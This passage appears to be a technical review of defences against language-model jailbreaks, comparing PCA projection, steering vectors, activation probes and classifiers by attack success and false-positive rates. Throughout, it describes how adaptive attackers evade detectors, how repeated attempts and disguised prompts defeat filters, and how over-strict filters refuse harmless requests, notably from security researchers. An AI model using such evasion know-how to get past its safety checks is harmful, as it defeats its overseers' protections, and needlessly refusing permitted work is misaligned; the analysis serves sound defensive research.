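Even these figures may be optimistic. In the study of backdoored radio controllers, projection failed completely against a trigger at roughly 30 degrees to the retained subspace. The simulation also stops at 30 degrees, while an attacker who knows about the projection would aim for zero. At zero degrees, the whole perturbation survives, and the attack's success rate should return to about 80%. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that EigenShield "cannot defend against attacks aligned with the preserved causal manifold".

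### What the EigenShield experiments tested

Darabi and colleagues report that the defence reduced the success rate of a collection of standard jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, from 55.6% to 4.2%. Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, reduced it to 19.8%. They also tested three automated attacks, GCG, TAP and AutoBreach. LLaVA, in the last row, is a vision-language model.

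| Model | Attack | Success without EigenShield | Success with EigenShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 85.67% | 16.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 88.12% | 19.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoBreach | 89.53% | 21.06% |
| GPT-2 | GCG | 92.13% | 20.54% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | GCG | 82.17% | 21.09% |

The conference paper calls these attacks adaptive and white-box. They adapt to the model under attack, but the paper describes none that optimised its prompts with the projection in place. Its discussion of risks says that the defence might in future encourage attacks built to evade such projections. The extended version, as posted in February 2025, covers only vision-language models and uses five standard image attacks, none of them aimed at the projection.

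In the experiments, EigenShield stopped many attacks that were not designed to get around it. Bhagoji and colleagues' original defence did too, but it was much weaker against white-box attackers. Nobody knows how much weaker EigenShield would be against such attackers. The drop might be smaller because they would have to work through words or pixels.

The measure of attack success is another problem. For the vision-language models, an attack counts as successful if Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, rates the answer as harmful. The paper reports the same service's scores for the language models. Perspective detects insults, threats, profanity and similar content, so polite, accurate instructions for something dangerous could score low. Gibberish could also score low, so a filter that damaged the embeddings too badly for the model to answer anything would look excellent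 by this measure.

To rule that out, the researchers would need to show that the model still answers harmless requests well. The conference paper's table for clean data reports only changes in toxicity, which fell by between 0 and 2 points. It has no figures for the accuracy of the answers or for how often the model refused a harmless request. The extended version mentions 1,000 ordinary photographs for establishing accuracy without attacks, but reports no accuracy on them. Both versions state that EigenShield preserves the meaning of harmless inputs, but neither supports this with a measurement of usefulness.

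The clean-data figures are hard to interpret. For four vision-language models, they equal the differences between two columns in the extended version that are labelled as attack success with ordinary images and adversarial text. On one set of prompts, attack success against LLaVA fell from 1.1% to 0.3%, or 0.8 points. But another table in the conference paper, also described as covering ordinary images with adversarial text from the same source, gives LLaVA a reduction of 63.1 points. A success rate of 1.1% can't fall by 63.1 points, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

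One result also fits badly with the explanation for why EigenShield works. If the discarded directions carried the attack, keeping more of them should let more attacks through. Darabi and colleagues tested two models while varying the share of candidate directions that the filter keeps. Keeping more lowered the attack success rate on both. Perhaps the attacks lie entirely in the directions that EigenShield classes as noise and always drops, but that would not explain why keeping more candidates helps.

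### Where jailbreaks lie in practice

Researchers could test EigenShield's central assumption directly by measuring how much of the change that jailbreaks make to a model's embeddings lies in the subspace that the projection keeps. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the average share of a set of vectors' squared length that lies in a chosen subspace. The score would be near 0 if the assumption held and near 1 if projection left the attacks almost unchanged. Perturbations at 60 degrees to the subspace would score 0.25.

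The evidence on language models is weaker, but it is not encouraging. *TERM* (2026) mapped activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that EigenShield defended. Different kinds of jailbreak landed in different regions and overlapped with harmless inputs. The paper cautions that such maps are only qualitative, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a real separation. The maps also show a later layer than the embeddings that EigenShield filters. Still, they show no sign of a single region that a defender could remove.

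Attackers can also control activations surprisingly well through words alone. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals. The attackers knew everything about the detector but could change only the prompt. One detector, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the activations line up with a "refusal" direction, which is associated with answers such as "I cannot". This is like projecting onto a single component, except that the defender picks the component for its meaning instead of its variance.

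The researchers set HiddenDetect to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On the language model Llama 2, 81% of the adaptive attacks produced a harmful answer, and 78% did so undetected. On another model, Vicuna, both figures were 90%. The attackers had to work through discrete text, but this gave the detector almost no protection.

Adding a second direction does not necessarily make a detector harder to evade. JBShield, another detector, scores a prompt along one direction for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags it only if both scores are high. An attacker therefore needs to make only one of the scores low enough. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) presents an attack that breaks JBShield.

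Zhang and colleagues instead propose a detector that tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer. It still detected 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna, but the researchers designed those attacks themselves.

None of these detectors uses PCA, and a subspace with hundreds of dimensions differs from a single direction. But a larger retained subspace gives the attacker more ways to influence the model, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to attack by changing the input text.

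### Projecting a correction instead of the input

Some newer defences use a subspace without discarding any of the input. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses steering vectors, which a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It computes a rough steering vector as the difference between the model's activations with and without a short safety reminder in front of the request.

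The difference that SafeSteer uses as a steering vector contains a lot of noise. To reduce this noise, SafeSteer collects such vectors from many requests and finds the main directions among them, much as PCA does. For each new request, it strengthens the part of the steering vector that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions and weakens the rest. It projects only the steering vector and leaves the input's own activations complete, so the projection can't delete anything the model needs for its answer.

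Across eight kinds of harmful input, the average attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 62.8% to 5.9%, though each kind had only 40 examples. Unlike the EigenShield papers, this one measured usefulness on ordinary tasks, where scores stayed the same or rose by 1% to 2%.

SafeSteer still depends on a safety classifier, which estimates the probability p that the request is harmful. The steering is proportional to 2p − 1. A request with p = 0.9 gets 80% of the maximum push towards safety. A request with p = 0.1 gets an equally strong push in the opposite direction, which is meant to make harmless answers more informative. An attacker who fools the classifier would therefore both disable the defence and steer the model away from caution.

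*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes how the defender chooses the subspace. It learns separate subspaces for images and text with a generalised eigen-decomposition. Where PCA looks for the direction v that maximises the variance vᵀAv of one dataset, this method compares two datasets with covariance matrices A and B, and maximises the ratio

vᵀAv / vᵀBv.

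A direction with a variance of 0.01 in one dataset and 0.0001 in the other has a ratio of 100, so it ranks above a direction with a variance of 50 in both, which has a ratio of 1. Ranking by ratio addresses PCA's tendency to drop rare signs of harm, provided the defender has examples of the harm to compare.

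## Whether the accuracy trade-off holds for AI safety classifiers

Researchers usually measure how much projection lowers clean accuracy on image test sets with similar numbers of images in each class. Almost all requests to a language model are harmless, so an operator needs to know separately how many harmless requests a filter will refuse, how many harmful ones it will miss, and how much computation it will add.

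### From accuracy to refused requests

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful. A filter that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. If it also catches 900 of the harmful ones, only about 8% of its flags are correct.

If a defence against evasion raises the false positive rate to 1.5%, the filter flags another 4,995 harmless messages. If the defence also catches 950 harmful messages instead of 900, it adds about 100 false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. That may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for rude language.

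A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a filter's new mistakes are false alarms or missed harmful messages. When Bhagoji and colleagues projected MNIST images onto 40 components, their network lost 0.76 percentage points of clean accuracy. A safety filter could lose the same amount on a half-harmful test set. If all the new mistakes were on harmless messages, the false positive rate would rise by 1.52 points, or about 15,200 more false alarms per million messages in traffic where about one message in 1,000 is harmful. If they were all on harmful messages, the filter would miss about 15 more per million messages in the same traffic.

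Some developers explicitly weight false positives against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set a probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With one dataset of each kind, a rise of half a percentage point in false positives on ordinary prompts cancels out a fall of five percentage points in missed attacks.

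The computing cost of projection is less of a worry. For a linear probe it is zero. If u holds the probe's weights on the k retained coordinates, the score is

uᵀ(U_kᵀx) + b = (U_ku)ᵀx + b.

The developer can multiply U_k by u once in advance and run the result as an ordinary probe. A projected linear probe is therefore a linear probe whose weight vector must lie in the retained subspace. Linear probes already need very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

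### What an attacker has to preserve

An attacker trying to get past a chatbot's filter can change a prompt as much as they like, provided the model still gives a useful answer. Projection forced attackers to make larger changes to fool some image classifiers, but requiring larger changes to a prompt helps only if it also makes the rewriting harder, which nobody has measured.

A better measure of the attacker's loss is how much worse the model's answers become. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and replies on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give 25%. A defence that forces attackers into heavier disguises could therefore reduce harm without stopping every attack. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers can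 look for ones that harm the answers less.

### Repeated attempts and account bans

Image experiments usually report the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, but someone attacking a filter can keep trying, and one success may be enough. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A defence that halves the chance per attempt lowers this to 72%, but the attacker can return it to 92% with about 100 attempts.

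Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and near-copies of a blocked prompt tend to fail too. Some goals also take more than one success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) model a complex scientific process as a series of steps, with the attacker needing an answer at each one. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attack that works on nearly every question removes this protection, so Anthropic's tests focus on finding such "universal" jailbreaks.

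The operator also has advantages that image experiments leave out. Outside attackers often don't have the filter's parameters, and an operator can limit attempts or ban accounts. If the operator bans an account after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 14% chance per account and needs about seven accounts on average.

The false positive rate limits how strict the operator can be. If flags fall at random, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of collecting three flags at a 0.05% rate, about an 8% chance at 1%, and about a 19% chance at 1.5%. A defence that raised the rate from 1% to 1.5% would therefore more than double the number of innocent people banned at three flags, or force the operator to tolerate more flags from everyone. In practice, flags would also cluster on people whose legitimate work resembles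 an attack, such as security researchers.

### Whether the leading components mark harm

Projection avoids a large loss of clean accuracy only if the retained components still separate harmful messages from harmless ones. The evidence from language models is mixed, and all of it comes from prompts not designed to evade the detector.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probe accuracy varied by at most five percentage points when between 4 and 64 components were kept. Such a small variation is reassuring in a study of how models represent information, but it could be too large for a filter. A false positive rate five points higher would mean almost 50,000 more false alarms per million messages.

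In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) treat PCA as one setting to tune. Their detector compares a prompt's activations with those of about 65,000 labelled examples and computes the share of its nearest neighbours that are malicious. On validation data, they looked for the settings that missed the fewest attacks with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. For text, the best settings used 64, 128 or 512 components, depending on the model, out of 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions. For images, the best settings used no PCA on all three models. On one model, 64 components did almost as well for images and cut the detector's running time from about a second to under 50 milliseconds.

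The false positive rate exceeded its 0.1% target on new data, reaching 6% on the test set for text on one model and 11% for images on another. A filter meant to raise about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless messages would raise 60,000 or more. An operator could easily blame projection for an increase like this, or overlook a loss of accuracy from projection because the increase hides it.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) is the closest published work to a test of PCA by itself. Its method, LatentBiopsy, computes the first principal component of the activations for 200 safe prompts, measures the angle between that component and each new prompt's activations, and flags prompts with unusual angles. On six small models, the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. Using the angles to several components made the separation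 worse.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still raise many false alarms. Llorente-Saguer also reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts. The test used equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts, so these figures imply false positive rates of about 7% to 13%. On the million messages, even the best model would flag about 70,000 harmless ones while catching 900 harmful ones. The harmful prompts also came from a dataset with very uniform wording, which Llorente-Saguer suspects may explain why they cluster tightly. Llorente-Saguer calls the effect of prompts written to evade the detector "entirely untested".

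Other results suggest that the leading components can miss the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plots both kinds of prompt on the top two components of the language model Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, and no straight line appears to separate them. The paper calls this an irregularity because its theory predicts that a model with strong safety training represents safety as a linear concept. The plot does not rule out a linear representation, since a direction with less variance might separate the two groups perfectly.

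PCA can miss the relevant directions even if there are only a few. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compares probes for different aspects of harmfulness and finds that their weight vectors lie mostly along one direction. PCA would keep that direction only if the activations vary a lot along it.

Some strong activation-based filters even do the opposite of projection. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measure how far a prompt lies from the average harmful prompt and the average safe one. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each difference by the standard deviation along that component:

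√((z₁ − μ₁)²/λ₁ + (z₂ − μ₂)²/λ₂ + …).

Here μᵢ is the group's average on component i and λᵢ is the variance. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a difference of 0.2 counts as 0.02 on the first component and as 2 on the second. The filter flagged about 1% of harmless prompts and added less than 0.001% to the computation of processing the prompt. Its best version had an average F1 of 90.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 88.9 for the best separate guard model. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught.

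*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) uses linear discriminant analysis to choose which layer to probe. This method finds the direction with the largest gap between the classes relative to the variation within them, so it too can favour a low-variance direction. Linear classifiers on the chosen layer scored above 90 in fields such as finance and regulation, but only in the low to mid 70s on toxic language.

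In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, large weights on low-variance components make a classifier both more accurate and easier to attack. If the same is true of activations, projection would remove some of the evidence that safety classifiers depend on, and developers would have to trade accuracy for robustness. The clean benchmark scores cannot show whether this trade-off exists.

### Gamma-Guard

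Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, report one of the largest gains in robustness for a safety classifier. They added small trainable networks to Meta's Llama Guard to correct its embeddings and its attention, which weighs different parts of the text. They also filtered out rapidly changing patterns in the first few layers. This filtering is a kind of projection, but onto fixed wave patterns instead of principal components, and they did not test it separately.

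Their headline result is a rise in accuracy on attacked inputs from at most 5% to about 95%, at a cost of 8 points on clean inputs. The detailed results for Llama Guard 3, averaged over 12 attacks, are slightly less dramatic:

| Dataset | Attacked, original | Attacked, Gamma-Guard | Clean, original | Clean, Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
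| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |

The clean scores are perfect because Lv and colleagues trusted a label only if Llama Guard 3, an OpenAI filter and human checkers all agreed on it, so the original Llama Guard 3 could not be marked wrong. Any change to the model could only lower its accuracy, so the 8-point drop may overstate the net loss.

An 8% error rate would still be a substantial drawback. If it applied equally to harmless and harmful messages, the filter would flag 79,920 harmless messages per million and miss 80 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Lv and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate, so the real split could be better or much worse. The additions increase the time per input by only about 2%.

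Applying more of the method's corrections made the classifier more robust. With the attention corrections switched off, accuracy on BeaverTails averaged 66% across five attacks and was 94% on clean inputs. With a correction every five layers, accuracy rose to 97% under attack and fell to 92% on clean inputs. The main tests used 100 examples per attack, so the two-point drop on clean inputs could easily be chance, but the gain of about 30 points under attack is too large to explain that easily.

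Lv and colleagues trained the additions on 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples from the same three datasets they used for testing. They describe no attack designed to defeat the additions. They therefore measured the trade-off only for familiar attacks, the setting in which projection also looked best on images.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues recruited testers to attack a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attacks, and none of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

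An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while increasing refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. However, those jailbreaks came from a fixed, automated collection. Testers who adapted their attacks had tried only the earlier version, which was too strict to deploy, so neither version has been shown to resist adaptive attacks while keeping refusals low.

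Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap by having people attack systems with low refusal rates. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table shows how much computing power each system uses relative to the first system.

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
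|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the separate classifiers, and testers found vulnerabilities in it at about half the rate. It could improve both rates because it reads each reply together with its prompt, which gives it evidence the older output classifier lacked. Its only drawback was that it used more compute, and later designs reversed that increase. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two systems before it, but still only about 500 per million.

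The ranking by robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. If the final system were only as robust as the two classifiers in sequence, testers making 198,000 independent attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The testing conditions also changed between systems, including the questions and the payments. Experts outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

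In one of the experiments, on about 7,000 recorded attacks and with a fixed refusal rate, the probe missed fewer attacks when it used activations from every layer of the model than when it used only some of them. With every layer, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Dropping layers is not the same as dropping principal components, but both discard information, and the result is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that a PCA layer made adversarially trained image networks less robust. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

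### Other activation-based filters

Kramár and colleagues' probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks show how much the trade-off depends on design. The table compares three of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The first three columns of figures show false positive rates, and the last two the share of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Harmless security questions | Very long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
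|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Linear probe, average over the text | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

The last probe catches almost every attack but flags 44% of the very long harmless prompts, probably because a longer text is more likely to contain a token with a high score. The selected probe, which uses the highest average score of any short passage, beats the simple linear probe on every measure in the table except very long harmless prompts. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe is least certain gave fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone.

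The selected probe flags harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers' false positives rose more on chemistry questions. A filter can have a very low average false-positive rate across all traffic and still be close to unusable for people who work in these fields.

Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten attacks adaptive, but another model rewrote each attack only once, without using the probe's responses. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that do adapt, and they suggest measures aimed at users instead.

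Informed attackers have defeated many activation-based filters. Zhang and colleagues' own detector held up better, but in a test on Llama 2 it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while catching 95% of ordinary jailbreaks. At the 5% rate, an operator would get 49,950 false alarms per million messages, about a hundred times the number of queries Anthropic's final system refuses.

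Other promising results provide little evidence of how well probes withstand attackers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three benchmarks for probes with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model they monitor, but it leaves adversarial robustness to future work. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed much larger language models used as monitors.

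### Which parts of the trade-off carry over

A strong baseline matters for safety classifiers, as it does for image classifiers. An undefended convolutional network beat Bhagoji and colleagues' projected networks on both accuracy and robustness. Language model filters have also reduced both false positives and false negatives by reading prompts and replies together or by combining token scores in better ways. Where developers have not yet made such changes, these are likely to help more than discarding principal components.

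The gap between familiar and informed attackers also exists for safety classifiers. A linear probe is still linear after projection, so an attacker who has its parameters can attack it in the same way. Attackers who lack the parameters and can only use words have a harder task, but the difficulty comes from those restrictions rather than from the projection.

The size of the trade-off on MNIST does not carry over to safety classifiers. Losing one percentage point of accuracy hardly matters on MNIST, but in a safety classifier it could mean 10,000 more refusals per million messages. A larger L2 distance also does not correspond to a fixed amount of rewriting in a prompt.

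No one has yet tested whether projection improves a safety classifier's accuracy trade-off. Human attackers adapted to the prototype and the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own detector, but none of these defences used PCA. Llorente-Saguer used PCA, as did Azov and colleagues, but both tested it only against fixed prompts. The closest supporting evidence comes from Subspace Defense, whose learned projection made text classifiers much more robust to word swaps with little loss of accuracy, though mostly on film reviews and news.

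A direct test would train the same probe with and without PCA and set both to the same false positive rate, on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The same attackers would then get the same number of attempts against each probe, with full knowledge of how it works.
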